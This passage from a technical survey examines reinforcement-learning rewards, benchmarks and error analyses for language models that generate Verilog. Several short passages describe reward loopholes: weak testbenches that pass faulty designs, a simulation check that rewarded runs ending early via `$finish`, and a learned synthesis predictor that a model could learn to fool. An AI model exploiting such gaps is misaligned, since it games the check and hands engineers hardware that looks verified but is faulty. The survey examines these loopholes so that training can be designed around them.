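where s is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the starting model restrains the change. Ordinary DPO includes all tokens of both answers. *QiMeng-SALV* includes only the lines behind the output in question, S₊ from the better attempt and S₋ from the worse one, so the faulty code for `last` does not count as a good example.

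On RTLLM v1.1, pass@1 was 48.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 57.4% after ordinary DPO on fully correct modules, and 62.6% when training credited individual outputs. Adding partly correct modules without removing their faulty lines lowered the score to 55.3%. Crediting individual outputs depends on those outputs being fairly independent. If they all rely on the same faulty state machine, there may be no correct output to credit.

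In *StepPRM-RTL*, Vijayaraghavan, Nitsure and colleagues (2026) score each step a model takes to build a design. For example, they split a two-bit counter into five steps, each with a reason and a code change: declare the module, add the clocked block, define the reset, add the increment and close the module. A simulator cannot test a half-written module, so they trained a second model to score the steps. It learned to score steps from known solutions higher than corrupted ones and to estimate how closely the unfinished code matches the final design. A tree search then uses these scores to explore alternatives, and fine-tuning gives more weight to the best sequences.

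The pipeline reached 85.7% pass@1 on VerilogEval with step scores, compared with 78.1% when it used only the final test result. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also found that weighting similarity to the reference too heavily sometimes penalised unusual but correct steps. Learned scores are easier to obtain than test results, but they can contain errors that a simulator would not make.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more reliable without widening the range of tasks it can solve. In *QiMeng-CRUX* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model first rewrites the request as a structured summary, and GRPO rewards both the summary and the share of matching outputs. Pass@1 on RTLLM v1.1 rose from 49.0% to 62.8%, while pass@10 fell from 72.0% to 71.5%. *QiMeng-SALV*, however, raised pass@10 by 11 points.

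*RTLSeek* rewards variety directly. The model may put several designs into one answer, and the reward grows with the number of structurally different designs that compile and the number that pass the testbench. Renaming a variable doesn't count as a difference. With the diversity reward, the first answer contained a correct design on 76% of RTLLM tasks, against 55% without it. But one correct design per answer was enough, and the model wrote 3.2 designs per answer instead of 1.7. The share of all designs that worked rose only from 35% to 40%. On tasks that the version without the diversity reward never solved, 13% of the designs were correct, so the extra variety did lead to some new solutions. Finding the working design among the others still requires a good testbench.

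### Formal equivalence instead of tests

An equivalence checker does not depend on random inputs. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a Verilog benchmark, describes how the checker joins two designs into one circuit, called a miter, which feeds both the same inputs and compares every output bit. A solver then searches for any input that makes the outputs differ. If it proves that none exists, the designs are equivalent. *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that this takes more computing time than simulation and still needs a trusted reference.

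*VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025) used equivalence checking to select data for supervised fine-tuning, not as a reward during reinforcement learning. Gemini wrote a question for each existing module, DeepSeek-R1 answered it, and Yosys compared the answer with the original module. An expert examined 100 examples and found no errors in the 50 that had passed the check. Of the 50 that had failed, 33 had only a faulty question, 8 had only faulty generated code, and 9 had both.

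In one failed example, the question specified a reset that takes effect immediately, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote one. The checker correctly found a difference, because the original module resets only on a clock tick. If this result had been used as a reward, training would have penalized the model for following instructions.

Filtering the data had mixed effects. Yubeaton and colleagues trained models on about 10,000 examples that had passed the check and, separately, on about 10,000 that had failed, using the original code as the answer in both cases. Training on the passing examples gave a pass@1 24.5 points higher on the project's own benchmark but 2.6 points lower on VerilogEval. One likely reason is that the check removed harder material, since modules that passed typically had about 24 lines and those that failed about 50. When Yubeaton and colleagues replaced the original code in the failed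 examples with DeepSeek-R1's, training on them gave better results on both benchmarks than training on the passing examples. The round trip in CodeV-R1 probably favours simple modules too.

### What the reward leaves out

A simulator can reward only the behaviour that its test inputs trigger. CodeV-R1's test sequences last 500 clock cycles, so a counter that should restart after 999 but runs on to 1,023 still passes. Random inputs can also miss rare values. If a circuit without memory has a 32-bit input and fails for only one value, 100,000 random inputs have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of including it. Faulty designs that pass receive full reward, so training makes such mistakes more likely, and a benchmark with a similarly weak testbench will not reveal them.

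Faulty tests can also produce wrong rewards. In *iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent ran most of the experiments behind a model for Verilog and GPU code. At first, the system counted a Verilog simulation as a pass if it printed no failure message, so it rewarded runs that stopped before finishing their checks, which can happen when a module contains the command `$finish`. The system now requires an explicit pass message. Other tests failed before they reached the generated code, because an input file was missing or the simulator was the wrong version. The training program leaves these attempts out of μ and σ, since counting them as failures would teach the model to avoid code that may have been correct.

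Functional tests also don't measure a design's power, performance (delay) or area, known together as PPA. A correct design that is twice as large as necessary gets the same reward as a compact one unless synthesis is part of the training loop. *ChipSeek* (2025) adds synthesis as a final stage and gives a PPA reward only to code that compiles, passes its tests and synthesises. For each of the three measures, this reward is the reference design's value divided by the generated design's. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) gives syntax a weight of 0.1, function 1 and PPA 10, so most of the reward for a correct design depends on its PPA.

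*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the three ratios together:

r = (P_ref / P_gen) × (A_ref / A_gen) × (D_ref / D_gen)

P, A and D stand for power, area and delay. A design with the same power as the reference, 20% less area and 10% more delay scores 1 × 1.25 × 0.91, or about 1.14, which beats the reference. But if the reference's slowest path already takes the whole clock period, the new design is too slow to use. A team with a fixed clock speed would need to reward only designs that meet timing.

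Synthesis is also much slower than a short simulation, and GRPO needs a score for every attempt. *AutoC2V* (2026), which translates C++ into Verilog, therefore trains a predictor on past synthesis results and uses its estimates as the reward for designs that pass a functional check. This makes training practical, but the model may learn to write code that the predictor scores too highly, so the final designs still need real synthesis.

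## What the tests of Verilog writing measure

The success rates given so far come mostly from VerilogEval and RTLLM, two benchmarks made of small problems. By 2025 the best systems solved nearly all of these problems, so researchers built harder benchmarks. Scores on the new benchmarks were much lower at first, but on some they have already recovered.

### VerilogEval and RTLLM

A VerilogEval problem consists of a description, a reference design and a testbench. The testbench feeds the same inputs to the reference design and the model's module, then compares their outputs. The six-line counter shown earlier is typical of the easier problems.

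RTLLM's 50 problems have longer solutions. They include clock dividers, pipelines and barrel shifters, which shift a row of bits by any number of places in one step. Its testbenches also check only behaviour.

Pinckney and colleagues report that GPT-4o passed 63% of VerilogEval's specification problems on the first attempt, and that agents had reached 94%. That left little room to measure further progress. Some of the problems had also appeared in training data.

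### CVDP

Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP) covers more of an engineer's job. NVIDIA engaged about 35 engineers, each with more than four years' experience, to write the problems, and they produced 1,313. Senior specialists reviewed them, and a language model flagged ambiguous wording and missing information. The final set has 783 problems in 13 categories. Of these, 617 require a single answer, and 166 are for agents, which can inspect a small collection of files and run tools.

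For most code problems, a hidden script simulates the model's code. Some categories ask the model to match code to a specification or test plan, and a program scores these answers by how much their wording overlaps with the reference answer. The language model o4-mini grades answers to questions about code.

One of the hardest categories asks for a checker, the part of a testbench that decides whether the outputs are right. For the decade counter, a checker could look like this:

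```verilog
reg [3:0] expected;
reg ready = 0;
always @(posedge clk) begin
  if (ready && cnt !== expected) $display("error");
  if (rst) ready <= 1;
  expected <= (rst || expected == 9) ? 0 : expected + 1;
end
```

After the first reset, the checker compares `cnt` with its own count, `expected`, on every tick. Before then, the two may differ even if the counter is correct. The checker uses `!==` because comparing an undefined value using `!=` gives an unknown result, which `if` treats as false. A checker written with `!=` would therefore accept a counter whose output never becomes defined. The CVDP problems involve larger designs than this counter and average 2,800 tokens of instructions and code.

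The table shows the 2025 paper's first-attempt pass rates, in per cent, for the single-answer code problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest overall.

| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Best of all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 36 | 53 | 53 |
| Write RTL from a description | 78 | 48 | 48 |
| Modify existing RTL | 56 | 45 | 45 |
| Improve existing RTL | 41 | 44 | 45 |
| Complete unfinished RTL | 94 | 34 | 37 |
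| Write test inputs | 68 | 25 | 25 |
| Write assertions | 68 | 19 | 23 |
| Write a checker | 53 | 6 | 11 |

Claude passed 34% of the problems overall, with about 42% on those that ask for RTL but only 18% on those that ask for verification code (test inputs, checkers and assertions). The models often wrote testbench code that didn't compile. Pinckney and colleagues suspect this is because testbenches are more procedural than RTL. But that makes them more like ordinary software, which models write well, so a shortage of public examples seems at least as likely.

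The comprehension scores are less reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63% on matching RTL to specifications and GPT-4.1 scored 10%, yet GPT-4.1 did slightly better at answering questions about RTL. The large gap in matching scores may reflect how the models phrased their answers. o4-mini got the highest mark in one category of questions and tied for the highest in the other, but it graded its own answers.

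The 2025 paper tested no agents because Pinckney and colleagues found no open-source, general-purpose hardware agent. Instead, they gave the models the agent problems as single prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 29% of them.

Newer systems have scored higher. In November 2026, *ChipArc* reported an agent system that passed 286 of 302 CVDP code problems, or 95%. It solved 182 in its first draft and the other 104 after retrying. The 302 probably exclude problems on writing test inputs, checkers and assertions, since the original set has 305 problems on writing, changing and debugging RTL. Other agents have reached 100% on some of these suites.

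### ChipBench

In *ChipBench*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took modules from programming-contest sites and open-source processor projects and wrote the descriptions themselves. They measured each design's size by its number of cells.

| Problems | Number | Average lines | Average cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 156 | 16 | 31 |
| RTLLM v2 | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| ChipBench, self-contained modules | 29 | 48 | 323 |
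| ChipBench, modules that use other modules | 6 | 120 | 361 |
| ChipBench, parts of processors | 9 | 68 | 862 |

The processor parts include arithmetic units and branch predictors, which predict what a program will do next. When a module uses other modules, the prompt contains their code and the model writes only the top-level module, because every model failed when it had to write the whole hierarchy. Each test combines hand-picked cases with more than 1,000 random inputs.

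GPT-4o passed about 65% of VerilogEval and RTLLM but 10% of ChipBench. MAGE, a system of several cooperating agents, passed 95% of VerilogEval but 37% of ChipBench. Yu and colleagues ran MAGE on DeepSeek-V3.2, so the choice of model may explain part of its drop. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash were the best single models on ChipBench, at 31%. These results date from February 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since.

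The headline scores also depend on few problems. Each is the average of three group scores, so each of the six hierarchical modules counts about five times as much as a self-contained one. In the processor group, the best models solved two of nine problems and the oldest solved one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1% overall, compared with 7% for the small Llama 3.1 8B, although it did reasonably well in other tests of Verilog writing. Its low score seems more likely to come from a problem with the format of its answers than from a lack of skill.

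ChipBench also has 89 debugging problems, in which Yu and colleagues planted an error such as a wrong operator or a value assigned one clock tick late. In one version, the model also receives the recorded signals from a simulation, as an engineer would. Models generally scored 5 to 20 points higher on debugging than on writing modules.

A further 132 problems ask for a reference model, a program in Python or a C++-based language that predicts what the circuit should output. Engineers find errors in the circuit by comparing its output with the program's. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote correct Python for 40% of the self-contained modules but for none of the others, even though models write Python far better than Verilog.

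### Measuring the circuit as well as its behaviour

These pass rates don't reflect a circuit's area or delay. Fu and colleagues also measured both in their study of 32 models on 202 problems from VerilogEval and RTLLM. In February and March 2026, each model attempted every problem five times, with no feedback between attempts.

An attempt had to compile, pass synthesis and pass its testbench, or it scored 0. For the rest, Fu and colleagues compared the circuit's area a, delay d and number of synthesis warnings w with those of an expert's reference design:

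cost = 0.5 × a / a_ref + 0.5 × d / d_ref + 0.1 × max(0, w − w_ref)

HQI = min(100 / cost, 100)

The Hardware Quality Index (HQI) compares a model's circuit with an expert's reference on area, delay and synthesis warnings. Suppose the reference counter occupies 40 square micrometres and has a delay of 0.20 nanoseconds, and a model's version occupies 52 and has a delay of 0.18. The area ratio is 1.3 and the delay ratio is 0.9. If synthesis also produces one more warning than for the reference, half of each ratio is added to 0.1 for the warning, giving 0.65 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 1.2. The HQI is 100/1.2, or about 83. One extra warning lowers the score as much as adding 20% of the reference's area. The score is capped at 100 even if a design beats the reference, so the index can't show whether a model designs better circuits than the expert.

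Suppose that three of the five attempts produce this counter and two fail. The best of five is 83, but the average attempt scores 50. Fu and colleagues report both numbers for each model, averaged over the 176 problems with a usable reference and weighted so that the most complex problem counts 24 times as much as the simplest. Coverage, the remaining column in the table, is the share of all 202 problems that the model solved at least once, weighted in the same way.

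| Model | Coverage (%) | HQI, best of five | HQI, average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 85.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.5 | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 81.4 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (open) | 60.3 | 63.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.3 | 46.6 | 24.5 |
| Mistral Nemo (open) | 22.3 | 18.1 | 9.4 |

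Among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, MiniMax-M2.5 scored highest in the study, 22 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Logic without memory was the easiest category, though the weakest models scored only about 50 there. State machines, communication protocols and memories were the hardest.

The gap between the best of five attempts and the average attempt ranged from 3.7 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 22.1 for GPT-5 Mini. Fu and colleagues consider this gap an obstacle to automated design, because keeping five candidates at each of four stages would produce 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A team with a good testbench can avoid testing so many combinations by choosing the best candidate after each stage.

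Several attempts with a cheaper model can also cost less than one attempt with a more expensive model. One attempt at a problem cost $0.002 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.26 with GPT-5 Pro. Five Flash attempts cost about a cent, and the best of them scored slightly higher than the best of five from GPT-5 Pro.

The share of problems solved in five attempts exceeds the best-of-five HQI by 7.5 points on average, from which Fu and colleagues conclude that simulation overstates how ready the designs are for hardware. But HQI also gives more weight to complex problems, which models solve less often, while the share solved counts every problem equally. GPT-4.1 solved about 77% of the problems, or 66.7% when weighted by complexity, and its HQI was 62.8, so most of its gap seems to come from the weighting. When its designs worked, they were usually close to the expert's in area and delay.

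### How open and proprietary models fail

Fu and colleagues sorted the 195 designs that failed synthesis into nine kinds of error. Among proprietary models, 46% of the errors were structural mistakes that the parser had missed, such as a misplaced `begin` or `end`. Another 12% were timeouts on circuits too large to synthesize within the 30-second limit, an error that only proprietary models made.

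In 40% of the open models' errors, the code lacked a required module, usually because the model omitted the outer `top_module`. Constructs with no hardware equivalent accounted for 29% of the errors and simulation commands for 13%. Fu and colleagues suggest that open models learned from more simulation code and less code meant for synthesis, though they note that their data can't establish the cause.

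Mistral Nemo, the weakest model in the study, produced 57 of the 195 failures and about three fifths of those from open models. So the contrast may be largely between one weak model and the rest. A missing outer module is also a formatting mistake, which a developer can correct with a better prompt or a few training examples.

### What the problems leave out

A working engineer often starts with thousands of lines of other people's code and must find the relevant part. CVDP skips this step by supplying only the files needed, at most 28,500 tokens per problem in the 2025 paper. A newer part of CVDP places 75 tasks inside public repositories with a median of 52 RTL files and about 17,000 lines, without telling the agent which files to edit. *ChipArc* passed 73 of them, so a codebase of this size is no longer a barrier in itself. Yu and colleagues describe industrial code as much larger, with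 single modules often longer than 10,000 lines.

*ChiProgramBench* (2026) requires an agent to rebuild a hidden circuit without seeing its source code, by applying signals to its pins and observing the responses. The 18 reference circuits have between 3,700 and 648,400 cells, so even the smallest is more than 100 times the size of the average VerilogEval solution.

Vague specifications are harder to include in a benchmark. CVDP's reviewers had good reason to remove ambiguous problems. If a description does not say whether a reset acts at once or on the next clock tick, a testbench that expects one will reject reasonable designs that do the other. An engineer would ask the architect which was meant, but a test with one description and one correct behaviour cannot measure whether a model notices that it needs to ask.

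These benchmarks also don't test timing closure, which means revising a design until every path in the finished layout is fast enough for the clock. HQI uses a delay estimated before the gates have positions or wires. It also gives partial credit for slow circuits, so a design with the reference's area and twice its delay scores 67, even if it is too slow for the chip's clock. Fu and colleagues list other checks that their study leaves out, such as whether signals pass safely between parts of a chip that run on different clocks.

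Verilog describes only digital circuits, but most chips also have analogue parts, which work with continuously varying voltages. A phone chip, for example, needs them to receive radio signals. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that lay out analogue circuits. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) combines 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks in which agents must go from a specification to a complete physical layout. Independent programs check the layout's function and physical correctness, along with timing and power for the digital circuits.

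Across 396 runs of six agents, 25.0% of the digital layouts and 35.2% of the analogue ones met all requirements. Agents sometimes found a valid design and then lost it while trying to improve it, or failed to repair a fault they had already diagnosed.

NVIDIA and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI agents for chip design, released another benchmark of the whole process on 14 October 2026. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Fable 5.1 is far stronger than the models in the 2025 CVDP paper, so the score is low mainly because the tasks are hard.

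### Newer versions and a public leaderboard

CVDP's maintainers released version 1.1.0 on 8 June 2026. According to Si2, a non-profit organisation of about 70 semiconductor and EDA companies, this version adds 100 problems from more than 40 open-source repositories. Some contain bugs inserted by hand, and others are larger than the earlier problems. The new version also includes a ready-made setup for testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which makes it easier to run the agent problems as intended.

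On 21 July, Si2 opened LBC-bench, a public leaderboard based on CVDP. Berke (2026) explains in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* that claims about models had been difficult to compare or reproduce. Developers can submit their own results, and badges mark open-source systems and independently verified scores. Visitors can see how each system was tested and run the same evaluation. They can also filter by CVDP release, which helps because a score of 95% on the 2025 problems would not be comparable to the same score on the larger problems added in June.

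*NotSoTiny* periodically adds new designs so that fewer of its problems are already in models' training data. The designs come from Tiny Tapeout, a project that lets hobbyists and students put small circuits on a shared chip, and the updates follow that project's release schedule. HPAI-BSC's *LLMs for Chip Design* lists a version from December 2025 with about 1,110 entries and one from July 2026 with about 1,150. A model that finished training before July 2026 can't have learned the newest designs from the benchmark, but the designers may have published their code earlier.

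## Whether specialised models write better Verilog than general ones

Fine-tuning a small model on Verilog usually improves it greatly, but the best general models still do better when each model gives a single answer. The comparison is uneven because the specialised models are much smaller and often build on older base models. Some specialised models come close to large general ones once they can check their own work.

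### Four kinds of error

The counter shown earlier comes from a June 2026 NVIDIA study, in which Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 156 VerilogEval problems. Each model answered every problem ten times, without running tools or seeing error messages.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds. With a syntactic error, the parser cannot read the code, for example because an `end` is missing. With a semantic error, the code parses but breaks another rule of the language, such as by assigning to an output in a clocked block without declaring it as a `reg`. The other two kinds are functional errors, where the code compiles but fails the testbench. A functional error is solvable if the model passed the same problem in at least one of its ten attempts, and unsolvable otherwise.

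Their example of a solvable error is a counter that should run from 0 to 9:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)            cnt <= 0;
  else if (cnt >= 10) cnt <= 0;
  else                cnt <= cnt + 1;
```

When `cnt` is 9, the condition `cnt >= 10` is false, so the counter goes on to 10 and each cycle takes eleven ticks instead of ten. The same mistake would count as unsolvable if the model had failed all ten times, so the label describes one model's record on a problem and is weak evidence of how hard the mistake is to fix.

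The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended in each way. Both CodeV-R1 models start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The "Distill" version was fine-tuned only on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the other also had reinforcement learning. ScaleRTL-32B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fine-tuned on long reasoning traces.

| Model | Passed | Functional, solvable | Functional, unsolvable | Syntactic | Semantic |
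|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (general) | 11.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 57.4 | 6.5 |
| CodeV-R1-Distill-7B | 66.3 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| CodeV-R1-7B | 69.7 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (general) | 49.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 24.7 | 11.0 |
| ScaleRTL-32B | 75.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (general) | 67.9 | 7.0 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (general) | 90.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

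CodeV-R1-7B, a small specialised model, narrowly beat GPT-5.1, a large commercial model. But GPT-5.4 (81.7%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (86.3%), GPT-5.3 Codex (89.0%) and Claude Opus 4.6 beat every specialised model in the study.

The base model's score of 11.9% probably understates its ability. CodeV-R1's developers measured 31.3% for their starting model on a newer version of VerilogEval, where the finished model scored about the same as it did here. Gemini 3 Pro led the 32 models that Fu and colleagues tested, yet the parser rejected its code in 29.3% of attempts. Some of the syntax errors may therefore come from how a model formats its answer.

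### More code compiles, and more fails its tests

Fine-tuning removed most of the errors that stop code from compiling. The combined rate of syntactic and semantic errors fell from 63.9% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 5.2% in CodeV-R1-Distill-7B, while functional errors rose from 24.1% to 28.5%. For ScaleRTL-32B, syntactic and semantic errors fell from 35.7% in the base model to 3.0%, while functional errors rose from 15.3% to 22.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches models to write code that compiles, and that the tests then expose gaps in the models' understanding of hardware.

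However, functional errors can rise even when the code improves, because more of it compiles and reaches the testbench. Of the attempts that compiled, 33% passed for the 7B base model and 70% for CodeV-R1-Distill-7B. For the 32B pair, the share barely changed, from 76% to 77%. The 32B results fit the conclusion well, but the 7B model also seems to have become better at writing circuits that behave correctly.

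Liu and colleagues also used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, to train two versions of the open reasoning model K2-Think. Each training step used eight tasks from ScaleRTL's data, with 32 attempts per task, and each run lasted about 500 steps. An answer earned 1 point for passing the testbench and 0.1 for having the right format.

| K2-Think version | Compilation errors (%) | Functional errors (%) | Passed (%) |
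|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.3 → 11.6 | 13.1 → 16.6 | 64.5 → 71.8 |
| With earlier reinforcement learning on general tasks | 18.8 → 10.3 | 14.0 → 16.7 | 67.1 → 73.1 |

Compilation errors fell and functional errors rose again, but about 70% of the drop in compilation errors turned into passes. The two versions differed more on individual problems. The one with earlier reinforcement learning lost none of the 107 problems it had usually passed. The other improved on 46 problems and got worse on 34, including 13 it had usually passed before and now never passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier training made the model more stable, but one run of each version is weak evidence.

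The researchers chose K2-Think to test whether skill in ordinary programming carries over to hardware design, and they describe its earlier training data as free of RTL. A model that had never seen Verilog could hardly have passed 64.5% of attempts, so that data must have included some.

### Does pre-training set the limit?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to write RTL is "strictly bounded by pretraining knowledge". Some of their own results fit this poorly. ScaleRTL's base model never solved 16 of the problems, though most of the code it wrote for each one compiled. ScaleRTL solved nine of those 16 at least once.

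They also argue that more practice cannot make up for missing knowledge, but practice clearly helped with state machines. Their evidence is the final scores. State machines made up about a quarter of the GRPO training tasks, yet the two K2-Think versions passed only 58% and 61% of attempts on them. Problems about connecting wires made up about 5% of the tasks, and the models passed about 90%. However, the version without earlier reinforcement learning rose from 44.1% to 60.6% on state machines, its largest gain on any type of problem, and by less than five points on wiring. State machines did have more room for improvement.

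"Unsolvable" is also a strong word for ten failed attempts without tools. Liu and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature, T, controls how randomly the program chooses each token. If the model gives a token probability p, the program picks it with probability proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 0.2 the exponent is 5, which strongly favours the most likely token.

Suppose that getting the counter right depends on a single token, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7. At a temperature of 0.2, the probability of picking the correct token falls to 0.3⁵ / (0.3⁵ + 0.7⁵), or 1.4%. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 13%, compared with 97% at a temperature of 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts could make some unsolvable problems solvable.

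The best single model solved 148 of the 156 problems, and all 17 together solved 150. The remaining six do not look especially hard. One asks only for eight flip-flops. Another asks for a flip-flop that stores the XOR of its input and its own output, and states that there is no reset:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) out <= in ^ out;
```

This line matches the description. In simulation, however, `out` starts undefined, and the XOR of an undefined value with anything is undefined, so `out` stays undefined. If the reference design starts at 0, a model can match it only by setting a starting value that the description doesn't specify.

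Other researchers have found this flaw in VerilogEval. *EvolVE* (2026) removed starting values from the reference designs in VerilogEval's second version and added explicit resets where needed. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review Verilog, describes two valid designs that each failed because of a single mismatch before the first clock tick. One design was checked in 100 comparisons and the other in 199.

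Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, tested seven older models on the same 156 problems and found 21 that none of them solved. Engineers confirmed flaws in 14 of the 21, such as unstated starting values and diagrams that contradicted the testbench. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 67.3% to 71.1% but left Claude 3.7's almost unchanged, so the flaws explain only a small part of most models' failures. They matter more for the strongest models. GPT-5.3 Codex passed exactly 80% of its attempts on the ten multiplexer problems, two of which are among the six problems that no model solved, so it solved the other eight every time.

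There is better evidence for a weaker form of the claim, that much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from abilities the base model already has. In *Kolpona* (Farazi, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), a general model improved sharply at Verilog without any ordinary training. A neuron in such a model adds the vector

u · silu(g·x) · (p·x)

to the model's internal state, where x is the neuron's input and silu is a function that stays close to zero when g·x is strongly negative. The vector g therefore decides when the neuron switches on, p measures something in the input, and u makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Farazi and colleagues had Claude look for a small model's bad habits and write neurons to suppress them. For example, the model sometimes wrote decimal digits after `4'b`, which introduces a binary number, so one neuron blocks the digits 2 to 9 there.

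Editing 16 neurons raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on VerilogEval v2 from 31.7% to 55.4%. More than half of the gain came from stopping the model from reasoning until it ran out of space without answering. The edits also helped with Python, which suggests they did not mainly teach the model about hardware. The model improved least on state machines, because its errors there were in the logic rather than in a repeated behaviour that editing one neuron could block.

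### Small models against the largest ones

A small specialised model can make up for some of its weaknesses by checking its work. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChipMATE*, fine-tuned two copies of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. One writes Verilog, and the other writes a Python program that predicts the circuit's output. Neither model has access to the other's code. A tool runs both pieces of code on 1,000 random inputs. If the outputs differ, each model receives a description of the first mismatch and can either correct its own code or leave it unchanged.

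The system keeps a correction only if it brings the outputs closer together. Without this rule, the exchange lowered the VerilogEval score by 12 to 14 points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to errors building up across rounds. With it, the pair scored about four points higher than the Verilog model alone. Like VeriCoder's tests, the system can still miss a shared misreading of the description.

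The table compares ChipMATE with GPT-5.5 and with the larger of the two models in Kolpona. The figures are pass@1 in per cent. The CVDP column covers the 78 problems that require writing RTL from a description, and the ChipBench column covers 30 self-contained modules.

| System | VerilogEval v2 | RTLLM v2 | ChipBench | CVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one answer | 84.7 | 63.2 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
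| ChipMATE 9B, Verilog model alone | 75.3 | 71.9 | 30.0 | 28.1 |
| ChipMATE 9B, both models | 80.1 | 75.8 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one answer | 73.1 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with Kolpona | 94.9 | 92.0 | 66.7 | 59.0 |

ChipMATE came within four points of GPT-5.5 on CVDP and beat it on RTLLM and, by two problems out of 30, on ChipBench. But ChipMATE could generate several candidates and correct them in up to three rounds, while GPT-5.5 answered once. The fine-tuned Verilog model alone was 16 points behind GPT-5.5 on CVDP, so checking closed most of the gap.

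Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, scored higher on VerilogEval with a single answer than CodeV-R1 did after fine-tuning. Kolpona made only one small edit inside the model, which encourages it to call a tool and left accuracy on practice tasks about the same. The rest of the gain came from running ten agents per task, each of which can compile and revise its design. The system then groups the ten designs by how they behave on the same random inputs and starts from the largest group.

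Longer simulations and further questions to the model can change which design Kolpona chooses. On VerilogEval, it chose a correct design for 148 of the 150 problems that at least one agent had solved. Farazi and colleagues could see VerilogEval results while developing the last stage of selection, so the 94.9% may somewhat overstate the system's performance, but they ran the other three benchmarks only once, with the finished system.

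Newer general models have also weakened the case for fine-tuning. Pan, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November for *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026). When it could fix only compilation errors, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 81.3% of RTLLM, more than both ChipMATE models together. When it could also write its own tests and revise its code, it passed 86.7% of RTLLM and 93.1% of VerilogEval v2. Stronger general models are now available.

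Specialised models have improved too. *RTL-Interact* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained to use design tools, scored 48.7% on the CVDP benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2, the general model that supplied its training examples, scored 2.0 points lower with tools. Reinforcement learning added 6.2 points to RTL-Interact's score, and without that gain it would have scored below DeepSeek-V3.2.

Specialised models may overfit to the wording of public benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues reworded the problems without changing their meaning, the score of the fine-tuned model CodeV fell by 9.6%. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly, and a general Llama model's score rose.

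### A specialised generator inside a general system

A specialised model can also work with a general one. The need for this is clearest on the CVDP benchmark, where earlier specialised models did badly. Deng, Yu and colleagues report in *ACE-RTL* (2026) that RTLCoder passed 3.3% of the problems that ask for RTL from a description and ScaleRTL passed 29.0%, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model, passed 49.5%. They suspect that the specialised models had trained on tasks that were too short and simple, with little practice in changing existing code.

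Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 1.7 million examples that include edits and repairs. To make an editing example, a language model removes a feature, such as a pipeline stage, from a working module, and the model being trained has to put it back. For a repair example, the language model inserts a bug that the model being trained has to fix. Training took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

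The resulting model, the generator, writes the Verilog in the ACE-RTL system. A simulator runs the code against the benchmark's tests, and Claude 4 Sonnet reads the results and suggests a fix. A coordinator, which also uses Claude, records what the system has tried. If the same failure persists for several rounds, the coordinator has the generator start again from the specification. Five copies of the system work in parallel for up to 30 rounds each, and all stop when one succeeds.

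MAGE, the older agent system in the next table, can run on either model. The first two result columns give pass@1 in per cent, and the others give the share of problems that a system solved in at least one run.

| CVDP task | Claude 4 Sonnet | Generator alone | MAGE with Claude | MAGE with generator | ACE-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write RTL from a description | 49.5 | 49.7 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 96.2 |
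| Complete unfinished RTL | 37.9 | 39.6 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| Modify existing RTL | 42.9 | 65.1 | 50.9 | 70.9 | 90.9 |
| Fix a bug | 51.4 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 91.4 |

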